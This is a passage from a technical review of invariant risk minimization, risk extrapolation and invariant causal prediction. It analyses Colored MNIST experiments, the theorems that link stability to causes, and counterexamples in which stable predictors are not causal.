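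These results are compatible with the DomainBed table. IRM and REx can train a network that does well after the colors reverse, but validation accuracy in the training environments can't identify it. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that DomainBed's settings for Colored MNIST are completely different from those of the original experiment. The paper describes a random search over 20 settings for each test environment, with three runs of each evaluation. The selection rule therefore may not explain the whole difference between 66.9% and 10.1%.

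One could instead use the validation data to check for stability, but stability alone doesn't distinguish a shape rule from guessing. A color rule scores 80% in one training environment and 90% in the other, while a shape rule scores 75% in both and guessing scores 50% in both. Someone still has to decide how much accuracy to trade for stability, and nothing in the training data determines that choice.

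### When to apply the penalty

The timing of the penalty also matters a great deal. The REx paper reports its best results from training with a weak penalty for about 100 epochs (passes through the data) and then raising the penalty sharply. An exponential schedule did significantly worse but stayed above 50%.

A penalty applied too early pushes the network toward a constant prediction, and one applied too late has little effect because the network has already memorized its training images. In the REx experiments, training a network with plain ERM for long enough drove both the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties toward zero, although neither was part of the objective.

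This result makes it hard to read a low penalty as a sign of success. The ERM network had satisfied both conditions on its training images in the least useful way, so the penalties could no longer change it.

The same experiments suggest a way to choose when to raise the penalty. The researchers kept a validation set in which color agreed with the label 85% of the time, the same as the training average, and tracked the gap between training and validation accuracy. Test accuracy was highest when they raised the penalty just as this gap began to grow. Measuring the gap requires no data from the test environment, so this method would remove one reason to look at that data. But the researchers found the pattern by studying Colored MNIST runs, and they say it needs testing on a different task.

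Zhang and colleagues tested how the starting point affects nine methods, including IRMv1 and V-REx, by first training the network with ERM for 0 to 250 epochs. Without this pretraining, all nine methods failed at all five penalty weights. IRMv1 ended at 54.0% and V-REx at 53.1%, which fits the idea that an early penalty leads to a nearly constant prediction. Pretraining helped, but the best amount varied by method, and too much could lower accuracy by more than 20 points.

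To give the methods a favorable start, Zhang and colleagues then trained a network on a version of the data without color, so that it learned only shape. They continued training it on the colored data with six of the methods, each at the largest penalty weight in its search range. Test accuracy fell as the networks shifted toward using color. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalties may be too weak to keep the network at the shape-based solution, or that the conditions they enforce may have unwanted solutions that also use color. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, failing to find the shape-based solution can't fully explain the failures from random initialization, since these networks started with that solution.

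Their remedy is to build a network with a wide range of features before applying any penalty. It works in rounds:

1. Train a network normally. On Colored MNIST it learns color.
2. Split the training images into those the network classified correctly and those it got wrong.
3. Train a second network to do well on both groups at once. Color is no longer enough, because it is mostly wrong on the second group, so this network has to learn something else.
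4. Train a final network to reproduce the outputs of both, so that it contains the features of each.

Training with IRMv1 or V-REx then starts from this network. One version freezes the features and trains only the classifier on top of them. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Starting point | IRMv1 | V-REx | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 54.0 | 53.1 | 27.3 |
| Network pretrained with ERM | 68.9 | 69.3 | 27.3 |
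| Rich features | 66.5 | 70.3 | 43.4 |
| Rich features, frozen | 69.9 | 69.9 | 35.6 |

A network trained without color reached 72.1% in the same study, so the best results are only two or three points short.

In the last row, ERM has the shape features available but still gets only 35.6%, because color predicts the training labels better. IRMv1 and V-REx get 69.9% from the same frozen features. The penalties therefore work well for choosing among existing features, but they are much less reliable when the whole network is trained with them. The rich features make less difference to IRMv1 than the first and last rows suggest. Compared with ordinary pretraining, they raise its accuracy by one point when frozen and lower it slightly when not. Zhang and colleagues point out that choosing settings on the test set makes ordinary pretraining look better than it should, because its results depend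 so heavily on the number of epochs.

### Changing the recipe

All of these results come from one recipe, with one set of flip rates. Several papers have varied it.

The REx paper tested its claim that REx copes better than IRM with covariate shift by adding an imbalance to the training environments. The link between color and label still varies as before. There are three versions, and in each a number $p$ sets the degree of imbalance:

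- Class imbalance: $p$ is the share of digits from 0 to 4.
- Digit imbalance: $p$ is the share of images showing a 1, 2, 6 or 7, with the digits 0 and 5 removed.
- Color imbalance: red and green each come in two versions, and $p$ is the share of the first version.

At $p = 0$, the two training environments share no inputs of the relevant kind. With the original IRM settings and three runs each, V-REx beat IRM in all three versions.

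Those settings might have suited IRM badly, so the researchers drew 340 random combinations of network width, learning rate, penalty weight, timing and other hyperparameters for each value of $p$. At small values of $p$, none of the 340 combinations took IRM above 50% at test. V-REx beat 50% in 4.4% of the trials with class imbalance and 23.7% with digit imbalance (both at $p = 0.1$), and in 2.0% with color imbalance (at $p = 0.2$). These results support the claim that REx handles this mixture of shifts better, but they offer little reassurance to a user, because 2.0% of 340 is only about seven settings and 50% is a low bar.

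At high values of $p$ the order reversed, and more settings were satisfactory for IRM than for REx. To count as satisfactory in this comparison, a network also had to do better in training than at test. This requirement excludes networks that have learned to answer the opposite of what the color suggests. Such networks are right 90% of the time at test even though they still rely on color, and REx produced more of them than IRM did.

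Covariate shift alone should give IRM no advantage over ERM. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) builds a version of Colored MNIST with only this kind of shift, and its analysis of such shifts finds that ERM and IRM approach the same solution as the amount of data increases.

In another of its versions, color follows the random variable that decides whether the label gets flipped, rather than the final label, with an error rate that differs between environments. Color is then neither a cause nor an effect of the label. By itself it carries almost no information about the label, since the two classes are about equally common. Combined with shape, however, it is very useful because it indicates which labels were flipped. A test for suspicious correlations between single features and the label would miss this relationship.

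Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, tested how different the training environments have to be for IRMv1 to work. They kept the average color error rate at 0.2 and varied the gap between the two environments, with ten runs per setting. IRMv1 did better than ERM once there was any gap. Its accuracy rose above 50% at a gap of 0.05 and, as the gap widened, came close to the 70.6% of a network trained without color.

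This pattern is expected from the two-bit version of the task. If $g$ is the gap in color's error rates between environments, the best predictor from color alone has an IRMv1 penalty of $0.72g^2$, so halving the gap cuts the penalty to a quarter. The original experiment has a gap of 0.1, with somewhat lower error rates. Environments found in practice may not differ by as much in how well the spurious feature predicts the label.

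IRM's performance can also fall dramatically when the spurious feature is strongly tied to the label, as Guo, Zhang and colleagues find in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*. This is worrying because the method is most needed when the spurious correlation is strong.

Choe and colleagues applied the same recipe to text, using short movie-review sentences labeled positive or negative. They replaced each sentence's final punctuation with a period or an exclamation mark, which stood in for color with the same error rates of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9. After the reversal, ERM scored 30.4% and IRMv1 scored 61.4%, almost the same as the 61.5% of a model trained without the added marks. The match is impressive, but the simple model, which averages word vectors, had little signal to learn from with a quarter of the labels flipped. Always answering with the more common label would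 have scored 52.2%.

### How much the networks still use color

Higher accuracy after the colors reverse is good but indirect evidence that a network relies less on color. A direct test would be to change an image's color, leave the shape alone, and see whether the prediction changes.

We can get part of the way there from the published accuracies. Let $a$ be a network's accuracy on images whose color agrees with the label, and $b$ its accuracy on the rest. The recipe chooses the color from the label without looking at the digit, so for each label the two groups contain the same mix of shapes. If a share $r$ of an environment's images have agreeing colors, the accuracy there is

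$$r\,a + (1 - r)\,b$$

This is a straight line in $r$ with slope $a - b$. The line is flat for a network that ignores color. The training environments together have $r = 0.85$ and the test environment has $r = 0.1$, so the slope is training accuracy minus test accuracy, all divided by 0.75.

| Network | Training minus test accuracy | Estimated $a - b$ |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | 3.9 points | 5.2 points |
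| V-REx | 2.8 points | 3.7 points |
| MM-REx | 6.3 points | 8.4 points |
| ERM on gray images | 0.5 points | 0.7 points |

These are rough estimates, since networks also do slightly better on images they have trained on. The last row shows the size of that effect, because the gray network has no color to use. (For ERM on colored images the calculation breaks down, and gives an $a$ above 100%. This is the memorization again.)

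If we recolored every image whose color agrees with its label so that it disagreed, IRM's accuracy would drop by about 5 points, so at least 5% of its predictions would have to change. The true number could be much larger, because a network might follow color for some digits and go against it for others, and these changes would partly cancel out in the accuracy. The main benefit of recoloring individual images is that it would reveal this cancellation. It would also show whether the remaining dependence on color is spread thinly over all images or concentrated in a few ambiguous digits.

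The REx paper comes close to such a test in two places. It plots risk and accuracy against the strength of the color correlation for several V-REx penalty weights, and the lines become flatter as the weight increases. The plots cover a range of environments, not just the reversed one, but they still show averages.

It also tracks accuracy on a set of gray images during training. After a few epochs, the network gets about 85% right in the training environments and 15% at test, as if it had learned only color. Yet its accuracy on gray images keeps improving, so the network is learning shape all along, but color outweighs shape whenever both are present. A test accuracy of 15% therefore reflects what the network relies on, not everything it has learned. Gray images are a less clean test than recolored ones, though, since they differ from everything in the training data.

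Arjovsky and colleagues also checked whether a given network output corresponds to the same probability of label 1 in every environment. They plotted the share of images with label 1 against the output, separately for each environment. If the environments share an optimal predictor, the curves coincide. The curves for IRM are much closer together than those for ERM, but they separate at extreme outputs. The researchers suspect that too few images produce such outputs for the differences to show up in training. IRM therefore meets its own criterion only approximately, even on the task designed for it.

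### Stability, difficulty or cause

If IRM and REx networks do use mostly shape, any of four properties of shape could explain it. Shape causes the label, and its relation to the label is the same in every environment. It is also harder to learn than color and predicts the training labels less well.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the two penalties work merely by avoiding the easiest feature. Some methods look for the second-easiest feature, on the theory that the easiest one is a shortcut. One of these, which they call PI, scored 70.9% on Colored MNIST, while IRMv1 and V-REx both scored 69.9%. They then changed the noise levels so that shape predicted the label better than color did. PI fell to 51.0%, while IRMv1 scored 80.3%, V-REx 84.0% and ERM 71.7%. All except PI used the frozen rich features. These results are good evidence that the two penalties do more than avoid the easy feature.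 They are also a reason to distrust the original task as a benchmark, since a method built on a false assumption can outscore the others on it.

How hard each feature is to learn still has some influence. Kamath and colleagues ran a flipped version in which color is the stable feature and shape the unstable one. In the two-bit description, this only renames the bits, so an ideal learner would do equally well on both versions. But IRMv1's failures were easier to see in the flipped version. The result evidently depends partly on how a network processes color and shape, which the two-bit description leaves out.

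The colored digits also can't show that IRM's kind of stability is the right one. Arjovsky and colleagues concede that conditional domain adaptation could in principle solve the task equally well. These methods look for features whose distribution, given the label, is the same in every environment. IRM instead requires the label's distribution, given the features, to be the same. On Colored MNIST both conditions favor shape, because the labels and the digits have the same distribution in every environment. Among images with label 1, the mix of shapes never changes, while the share of red images is 80% in one training environment and 90% in the other.

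If the mix of digits did change between environments, IRM and conditional domain adaptation would give different results. Arjovsky and colleagues prove this for a simple case with a finite set of inputs, a randomly flipped label and a fixed relation between input and label. ERM would handle this case easily, but for almost any two input distributions, conditional domain adaptation rejects every useful representation. The reasons to prefer IRM's condition therefore come from the proof, not from the 66.9% accuracy.

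Stability and cause remain to be separated, which requires a dataset in which the causal feature is not the stable one. Choe and colleagues built one, although their purpose was to test how IRMv1 performs when a relation is only roughly stable. They left the color error rates at 0.2 and 0.1 but let the rate of label flips differ between the two training environments, with an average of 25%. Shape is still a cause of the label and color is still an effect, but shape no longer predicts the label equally well in both environments.

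Small differences in flip rate did not reduce accuracy. IRMv1 scored 70.4% at test when the flip rates were 5 percentage points apart, compared with 66.2% when they were equal. It's not clear why accuracy rose. At a difference of 10 points, which is also the difference between the color error rates, accuracy was close to 50%. It kept falling as the difference grew, and eventually reached the level of ERM, which relies on color. IRMv1 shifted gradually from shape to color as color became the more stable of the two.

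The experiment with different color gaps shows that a stable feature need not be a cause. When color has the same error rate in both training environments, its relationship to the label is perfectly stable, but color is still only an effect of the label. Choe and colleagues note that no algorithm could then tell which correlation is spurious. For gaps below 0.05, IRMv1 scored no better than guessing on the reversed colors.

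The causal structure stayed the same throughout both experiments, and IRMv1 used whichever feature had a stable relationship with the label. This doesn't refute the theory behind IRM, whose assumptions exclude the first experiment because changing the rate of label flips changes the expected label for a given shape. But it means that success on Colored MNIST is evidence about causes only to the extent that some further assumption ties causes to stability.

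## When stability identifies causes

IRM and REx take their link between stability and causes from an older method, invariant causal prediction (ICP). Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from a simple property of structural causal models. An intervention on the inputs leaves the equation for the label alone, so the label depends on its direct causes in the same way in every environment. For linear data, and leaving out the intercept, this means

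$$Y^e = X^e\gamma^* + \varepsilon^e$$

The weights $\gamma^*$ are nonzero only for some set $S^*$ of inputs. The noise $\varepsilon^e$ is independent of those inputs and has the same distribution in every environment. The direct causes of $Y$ form such a set if no environment intervenes on $Y$ and no hidden variable influences both $Y$ and its causes. A set of indirect causes, or a set that omits a direct cause, might not qualify.

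### Testing every set of inputs

ICP uses this property in reverse, by searching for sets of inputs that behave as the direct causes would. The faster of its two versions works as follows:

1. For every subset of the inputs, including the empty one, fit a regression of the label on that subset, using the pooled data.
2. Compare the residuals (the regression's errors) between environments. Reject the subset if their mean or variance differs significantly.
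3. Report only those inputs that appear in every subset that survived.

Step 3 is necessary because the direct causes are rarely the only stable set. The chain in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$ shows this. Suppose we have unlimited data and only one of the chain's three noise terms changes between environments.

| Noise that changes | Sets with stable residuals | ICP reports |
|---|---|---|
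| in the cause $X_1$ | $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$ | $X_1$ |
| in the effect $X_2$ | the empty set and $\{X_1\}$ | nothing |
| in the label $Y$ | none | no cause, since the model itself fails |

In the first row, using both inputs gives a perfectly stable regression, although one of them is an effect. ICP avoids selecting the effect as a cause by keeping only the inputs that appear in every stable set. In the second row, the label's distribution looks the same in both environments without conditioning on any inputs, so the data provide no evidence to ICP that any input is a cause. Peters and colleagues point out that intervening on an effect can only rule out that effect as a cause.

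ICP's main guarantee limits false positives. If each test wrongly rejects a stable set with probability at most $\alpha$, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$ every input that ICP reports belongs to $S^*$. This is because $S^*$ passes its test with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and when it passes, the intersection of the accepted sets can't contain anything outside $S^*$. The guarantee holds for finite samples and any number of environments, and it doesn't require knowing which variables the interventions affected. With a single environment, ICP reports nothing.

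If a set of causes and a separate set of effects are both stable, ICP has no inputs left after intersecting them. By contrast, IRM and REx always return the predictor with the lowest risk among those that meet their conditions.

In an example from yeast genetics, the activity of one gene, YMR321C, varies more in experiments that knock out other genes than in unmodified yeast, so the empty set of predictors fails the invariance test. Once the regression includes the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference is no longer significant. ICP will then report YPL273W, unless some set without that gene also passes the test, in which case it will report nothing.

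The guarantee depends on the label's noise staying the same across environments. In the original version of the chain, the noise changes, because $\sigma^2$ sets the noise in both $X_1$ and $Y$ and is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The residual variance given $X_1$ doubles, which any reasonable test will detect. The residual variance changes by only about 2% given $X_2$ alone, and by about 4% given both inputs. With 1,000 samples per environment, the ratio of two estimated variances has a standard error of about 6%, so ICP would usually accept both of these sets. Their intersection is $X_2$, so ICP would report $X_2$ as a cause of the label when it is an effect. With far more data, ICP would reject every set. Peters and colleagues write that a similar violation, in which the environment affects the label directly, usually reduces power without producing false conclusions, but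 this chain is an exception.

Peters and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, ICP finds all of the direct causes in linear models with Gaussian noise and no hidden variables if the interventions are rich enough. One sufficient design combines data collected without interventions with one experiment for each input, which fixes that input at a value other than its usual mean. Another uses only two environments, the second of which randomly rescales the noise in every input at once.

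Without the condition about the mean, stability may identify none of the causes. In a counterexample from Peters and colleagues, $Y = X_2 + X_3 + \varepsilon_Y$ and $X_3 = -X_2 + \varepsilon_3$, so the two causes partly cancel and $Y$ equals $\varepsilon_3 + \varepsilon_Y$. Fixing $X_2$ at zero gives the same distribution of $Y$. So does fixing $X_3$ at zero, if the noise in $X_2$ has the same distribution as $\varepsilon_3$. The empty set of predictors is then accepted across all three environments, and neither cause is identified. Such exact cancellations are unusual, and Peters and colleagues expect that in practice fewer interventions will often be enough. They prove that for some causal structures with generic coefficients, a single intervention on the right cause identifies all the causes.

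Two practical limits kept ICP from being used in deep learning. First, it tests subsets of the inputs, and twenty inputs already have more than a million subsets. Second, the inputs must be meaningful variables, and no subset of pixels causes a label in the way that one gene's activity may cause another's.

### What IRM's theorem says

IRM was meant to remove both limits, and its main theorem covers inputs that mix causes with effects. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that the label depends linearly on an unobserved stable part $Z_1$, and that we observe only a mixture of $Z_1$ with something else:

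$$Y^e = \gamma^\top Z_1^e + \varepsilon^e, \qquad X^e = S(Z_1^e, Z_2^e)$$

The noise has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1$. The other part, $Z_2$, may be correlated with both $Z_1$ and the noise, as an effect of the label would be. The matrix $S$ is fixed, and some linear map must recover $Z_1$ from $X$.

Let $d$ be the number of inputs and $r$ the rank of the representation $\Phi$, meaning the number of independent directions of the input that it keeps. The theorem requires more than

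$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training environments, and they must lie in "linear general position". For every nonzero vector $x$, the vectors

$$\mathbb{E}\left[X^eX^{e\top}\right]x - \mathbb{E}\left[X^e\varepsilon^e\right]$$

from the different environments must together span more than $d-r$ dimensions. If so, any representation of rank $r$ that satisfies the IRM constraint in the training environments satisfies it in all environments.

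If a predictor's weights differ from the stable ones by $x$, then with squared error the vector above is half the gradient of its risk in environment $e$. Under the IRM constraint, no change to the classifier on top of $\Phi$ can lower the risk in any environment, so the predictor's gradients must all lie in the subspace that $\Phi$ discards, which has only $d-r$ dimensions. If each predictor other than the stable one has gradients that span more than $d-r$ dimensions across environments, only the stable predictor can satisfy the constraint.

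The required number of environments depends heavily on the rank of the representation. With 20 inputs, a rank-1 representation needs at least 40 environments and a rank-10 representation needs at least 13. A full-rank representation needs two, but it can satisfy the constraint only if the best regression on all the inputs is already the same in every environment.

Another theorem in the same paper shows that the covariance matrices that violate general position have measure zero, so matrices picked at random would satisfy the condition. But real environments aren't picked at random, and the chain violates it. If a predictor's weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ sum to 1, its errors come only from the noise in $Y$ and in $X_2$, so they are uncorrelated with $X_1$ in every environment. All of its gradients therefore point along the $X_2$ axis and span one dimension, but general position requires two.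 This remains true however many environments we add with different noise levels, unless the coefficients also change, such as how strongly $Y$ affects $X_2$.

Yet IRM recovers the causal regression on the chain from two environments, as the earlier calculation showed. So the theorem's condition is sufficient but far from necessary, and the theorem doesn't explain why IRM succeeds on the IRM paper's opening example. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic and say that two environments are often enough.

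Three other limits matter more for the claim about causes.

First, the theorem applies to representations that satisfy the constraint exactly, with exact expectations. It doesn't imply that training with the IRMv1 penalty, at a finite weight and on finite data, will find such a representation.

Second, the theorem does not require $Z_1$ to be a cause. Suppose the label is the reading of a noisy thermometer and $Z_1$ is the reading of a perfectly accurate one beside it. The theorem can still apply, although neither reading causes the other. The causal interpretation comes from a separate step, in which Arjovsky and colleagues define the set of all environments to include every intervention that leaves the expected label, given its direct causes, unchanged. They write that only the direct causes give an invariant predictor across this set. If one cares about a smaller set of environments, a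 predictor can be invariant across all of them and still use variables other than the direct causes.

The last limit is that the guarantee covers only the linear case. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to state a nonlinear version of general position, prove that it almost always holds, and derive a similar guarantee, but they report that they were unable to. Their paper, which introduced both IRM and Colored MNIST, therefore provides no recovery theorem for the neural networks trained on Colored MNIST.

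### REx's two theorems

REx requires only that the risks be equal across environments, which is a weaker condition than ICP's requirement that the whole distribution of the residuals be the same. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* shows that equal risks can still be enough to identify causes. In both of its theorems, a predictor "satisfies REx" if its risk is exactly the same in every environment and no other such predictor has lower risk.

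The linear theorem requires three distinct interventions on each input, each fixing that input at a different value. Let the true weights be $\gamma$ and the predictor's weights $\beta$, so that the mistakes are $\alpha = \gamma - \beta$. Suppose some weights are wrong. Among the inputs with wrong weights, choose one, $X_j$, that has no other such input downstream of it. Now fix $X_j$ at the value $x$. The rest of the prediction error, $U = \sum_{i \ne j}\alpha_iX_i + \varepsilon$, keeps its distribution, because nothing in it depends on $X_j$. The risk is then

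$$R(x) = \alpha_j^2x^2 + 2\alpha_jx\,\mathbb{E}[U] + \mathbb{E}[U^2]$$

This is a parabola in $x$, so it takes any given value at most twice. Three different values of $x$ can't all give the same risk unless $\alpha_j = 0$, which contradicts the choice of $X_j$. So all the weights are correct.

Two interventions can fail to identify the causes. In the chain, a predictor that puts a weight of $b$ on the effect has an extra risk of $b^2x^2$ when we fix $X_2$ at $x$. Fixing it at 1 and then at −1 adds $b^2$ both times, so the risks are equal for any $b$. A third experiment at 2 adds $4b^2$, so the risks are then equal only if $b = 0$. We need the third experiment because we compare only risks. ICP compares more than the average squared error, so it needs only one such experiment per input, plus data without interventions.

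The second theorem does not assume linearity and applies to any structural causal model. The loss must be a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected loss is minimized only by predicting the true distribution of the label. This generality requires the set of environments to contain every possible intervention on the inputs.

A wrong weight in a linear model affects predictions across the whole range of $X_j$, so three values are enough to detect it. A nonlinear predictor can be wrong at one input $x$ and right everywhere else. To detect that mistake, the proof uses the environment in which every example has input $x$. Since the mistake could be at any input, the proof needs one such environment for each $x$, and with continuous inputs there are uncountably many. The REx paper says the theorem is only meant to give insight into how REx relates to causal invariance.

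The proof also shows that the set of environments identifies the causes here, and that REx's penalty on unequal risks isn't needed. By assumption, the true causal mechanism has the same risk in every environment, and any other predictor has a higher risk in at least one. The causal mechanism therefore has the lowest worst-case risk too. Group DRO, which minimizes the worst-case risk without requiring equal risks, would find it just as well if trained on all those environments. By contrast, as the REx paper notes, ERM's solution depends on how much data comes from each environment, so ERM can rely on a spurious feature even when the set contains every intervention.

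### The assumptions side by side

| Result | Model of the data | What has to stay fixed | Environments needed | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICP, false positives | Linear | Label's weights and noise distribution | Any number | With probability at least $1-\alpha$, ICP reports only true causes |
| ICP, full recovery | Linear, Gaussian, no hidden variables | Same | One intervention per input plus unaltered data, or two environments if the second rescales all input noise | ICP finds all direct causes |
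| IRM | Linear, with the stable part recoverable from the inputs | Weights on the stable part | More than $d-r+d/r$ in general position | A predictor invariant in training is invariant everywhere |
| REx, linear | Linear, Gaussian, direct causes among the inputs | Label's equation | Three interventions on each input | The predictor has the causal weights |
| REx, general | Any structural causal model, direct causes among the inputs, label equally predictable at every input | Label's equation | Every possible intervention on the inputs | The predictor matches the causal mechanism |

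IRM restricts the label least, since it allows the amount of noise to change between environments, but its causal claim is also the weakest. Only the result in the first row allows for finite samples. The results in the other four rows require exact knowledge of each environment's distribution, and those for IRM and REx also require that training has met the method's condition exactly.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) makes the much broader claim that any solution to the IRM objective recovers the causal features, given a structural causal model and "sufficient environment diversity". Against this background, the claim deserves some suspicion, because the proposition is not restricted to linear data and does not specify how many environments are needed.

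The proposition depends almost entirely on two assumptions. The first is that the environments are diverse, which Fokoué explains only by saying that they "span the do-distribution", roughly the full range of interventions. This is close to what REx's general theorem assumes. The second is that stable features are causal. An earlier proof in the paper uses the step that a feature whose relation to the label never varied would be invariant "and hence causal". Moonlight is a counterexample to that step because it has a stable relation to the tides without causing them. So is a color that agrees with the label equally often in every environment. If "causal" just means "stable", the proposition reduces to the claim that a method that searches for stable features finds them.

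The proof doesn't fill the gap. It cites "Theorem 1" of the IRM paper, but that paper numbers all its statements in one sequence, and the first is an example, the chain. The closest result is Theorem 9, which covers the linear case and assumes the environments are in general position.

Fokoué's conclusion that the learned representation is a sufficient statistic for the causal features also has a problem. This would normally mean that the representation keeps all the relevant information about those features, which IRM doesn't require. For example, if a label is the sum of two causes plus noise, a representation that outputs only their sum can satisfy the IRM constraint with the lowest possible risk, but nobody could recover the two causes from it.

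None of Fokoué's four demonstrations trains IRM, so they don't test the proposition. In the one modelled on Colored MNIST, ERM's accuracy falls to 14% when the color correlation is strongest and then reverses, while a "causal predictor" stays near 85%. But that predictor receives only the shape feature, so the comparison shows the benefit of knowing which feature is causal and doesn't test whether IRM could find it.

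### Simulations with known weights

In a linear simulation the researchers choose the causal weights, so they can check directly whether a method has found them. This is a better test of causal learning than accuracy on reversed colors. Arjovsky and colleagues enlarged the chain to ten causes and ten effects and varied three things:

- Whether the method sees the causes and effects as separate inputs or "scrambled" by a rotation that mixes all 20.
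- Whether a hidden ten-dimensional variable influences the causes, the label and the effects.
- Whether the noise that changes between environments is in the label or in the effects.

That gives eight setups, each with three training environments (noise settings of 0.2, 2 and 5) and 1,000 samples. IRM here means IRMv1, with its penalty weight chosen using the third environment.

IRM estimated the weights most accurately in all eight setups, and in most of them its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. This is the original paper's strongest evidence that IRM can find causes, because the theorem doesn't cover these setups. A representation that keeps exactly the ten causes has rank 10. The theorem requires at least 13 environments for that rank, and the experiment had three. The hidden variable also violates the theorem's assumption that the noise is independent of the causes.

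ICP did not identify most inputs as causes, so it did much worse than IRM on the causal weights and made only small errors on the non-causal ones. The comparison is a little unfair to ICP, because only one of the eight setups (separate inputs, no hidden variable and constant noise in the label) meets its assumptions, and because a method that reports no causes when the evidence is inconclusive will always score badly on the size of its weights.

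The REx paper repeated the simulations with seven trials per setup. The table gives the average squared error of the weights in the four setups without a hidden variable. The two papers use the terms for the noise conditions in opposite ways, so the table labels each setup by the noise that varies. These labels follow the REx paper because its algebra fits its results.

| Varying noise | Inputs | Causal weights, IRM | Causal weights, REx | Non-causal weights, IRM | Non-causal weights, REx |
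|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects | Separate | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Effects | Scrambled | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Label | Separate | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.10 | 19.15 |
| Label | Scrambled | 0.039 | 7.76 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

When the noise in the effects varies, REx nearly matches IRM. Adding the hidden variable changes little, and no error for either method exceeds 0.006. These setups are easy for REx because any weight on an effect makes the risk rise with the noise in that effect. A single number scales the noise in all ten effects, so these increases can't cancel out, and two environments would be enough to reveal any weight on an effect. The theorem would require 60 interventions for 20 inputs because it also covers less convenient cases.

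When the noise in the label varies, REx fails badly. Its error on the non-causal weights is 19.15, compared with IRM's 0.10. This is expected, since equal risk on the chain favors the effect when label noise varies. But on the chain REx drops the cause completely, whereas here its causal weights are nearly right (unless the true weights are tiny) and it puts very large weights on the effects. Perhaps ten effects allow many more ways to equalize the risks than one does.

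The non-causal error is exactly zero in every scrambled setup, even where REx's causal error is 7.76, probably because of how the errors are scored. After scrambling, every input is a mixture of causes and effects, so if an input counts as non-causal only when its true weight is zero, no inputs count as non-causal. The "causal" error in those rows is probably the error on all the weights, and it is the only informative column.

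### From robustness back to causes

All of these results concern whether a stability condition identifies causes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, instead start from an agent that already copes well with change and ask what it must know. They measure how well it copes by its regret, the gap between its performance in an environment and that of the best possible policy there.

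Richens and Everitt prove that any agent with bounded regret under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. If the agent is optimal, the model is exact. Earlier work had shown the converse, that a causal model is enough to find low-regret policies after a shift. Richens and Everitt's proof works out the causal model from the agent's policy under many shifts. They use this method to recover causal structure from the behavior of such an agent on synthetic data.

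The theorem that robustness requires causal knowledge does not support IRM and REx, although both aim for robustness, because it applies to agents with low regret, and a predictor that uses only causes can have very high regret. On the chain at $\sigma^2 = 20$, the causal regression has a risk of 20, while the best regression for that environment has a risk of 0.95 because it also uses the effect. IRM is designed to give up that accuracy to protect against environments in which someone intervenes on the effect. An agent with low regret must use the effect in environments where it is informative and stop using it in the others. Its policy must therefore change with the environment, and it needs to know how the effect arises as well as what causes the label.

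The required set of shifts is also large, as in REx's general theorem. Good accuracy in one new environment, such as the reversed colors of Colored MNIST, falls far short of what the result requires. Richens and Everitt conclude from the result that even in ordinary training, agents that minimize a loss across many environments have an incentive to learn a causal model. That incentive comes from the variety of the environments and doesn't depend on a penalty like those in IRM and REx.

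## Stable predictors that are not causal

A label's direct causes predict it stably as long as no environment changes the equation that determines the label. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, calls the proof trivial and traces the idea to a 1943 paper by the economist Trygve Haavelmo.

Finding causes from stability requires that stable predictors be causal, which isn't true in general. According to Bühlmann, one typically can't identify the causes without very many environments or specific assumptions, such as nonlinear relations or non-Gaussian noise. Training data often come from only two or three environments, so a feature can look stable just because none of them disturbed it.

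### An effect with equal risk

The chain in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$ gives a simple counterexample. Predicting $Y$ from its effect $X_2$ has a risk of 1 in both training environments, while predicting it from its cause $X_1$ has risks of 10 and 20, so a method that requires equal risks chooses the effect. More environments of the same sort wouldn't help, because the effect's risk is still 1 when $\sigma^2$ is 50 or 500.

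The appendix of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* derives this result for arbitrary coefficients. Let $Y \leftarrow w_1X_1 + N_Y$ and $X_2 \leftarrow w_2Y + N_2$, and let the three noise variances be $\sigma_1^2$, $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. The predictor $\alpha X_1 + \beta X_2$ then has risk

$$\left(\alpha + w_1(\beta w_2 - 1)\right)^2\sigma_1^2 + (\beta w_2 - 1)^2\sigma_Y^2 + \beta^2\sigma_2^2$$

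If only $\sigma_Y^2$ changes between environments, the middle term must vanish for the risks to be equal, so $\beta = 1/w_2$. The first term then becomes $\alpha^2\sigma_1^2$, which is lowest at $\alpha = 0$. The resulting predictor is $X_2/w_2$, which recovers the label by inverting the effect's equation. In our chain the noise in $X_1$ also changes, so the first term must vanish too, which gives the same predictor.

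How much harm this does depends on how the equation for $X_2$ later changes. At $\sigma^2 = 10$, the causal regression has a risk of 10 under any such change. The table gives the risk of predicting $Y$ by $X_2$ under each of several changes.

| Change to $X_2$ | Risk of predicting by $X_2$ | Better than the cause |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | yes |
| noise variance becomes $\tau^2$ | $\tau^2$ | if $\tau^2 < 10$ |
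| shift by a constant $s$ | $1 + s^2$ | if $s$ is between −3 and 3 |
| fixed at the value $k$ | $20 + k^2$ | never |

The effect remains the better predictor under mild disturbances, but fixing $X_2$ cuts its link to the label entirely. Even the most favorable value, $k = 0$, then gives a risk of 20, the same as always predicting zero.

The counterexample works only if the label noise varies, and the inventors of the two methods disagree about whether to allow this. The REx paper calls its ban on interventions on the label "not overly restrictive", while Arjovsky and colleagues argue that noise levels do vary in real problems. Allowing the noise to vary seems safer when people assign the labels, since annotators at one hospital may well be less careful than those at another.

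### IRM's narrow margin

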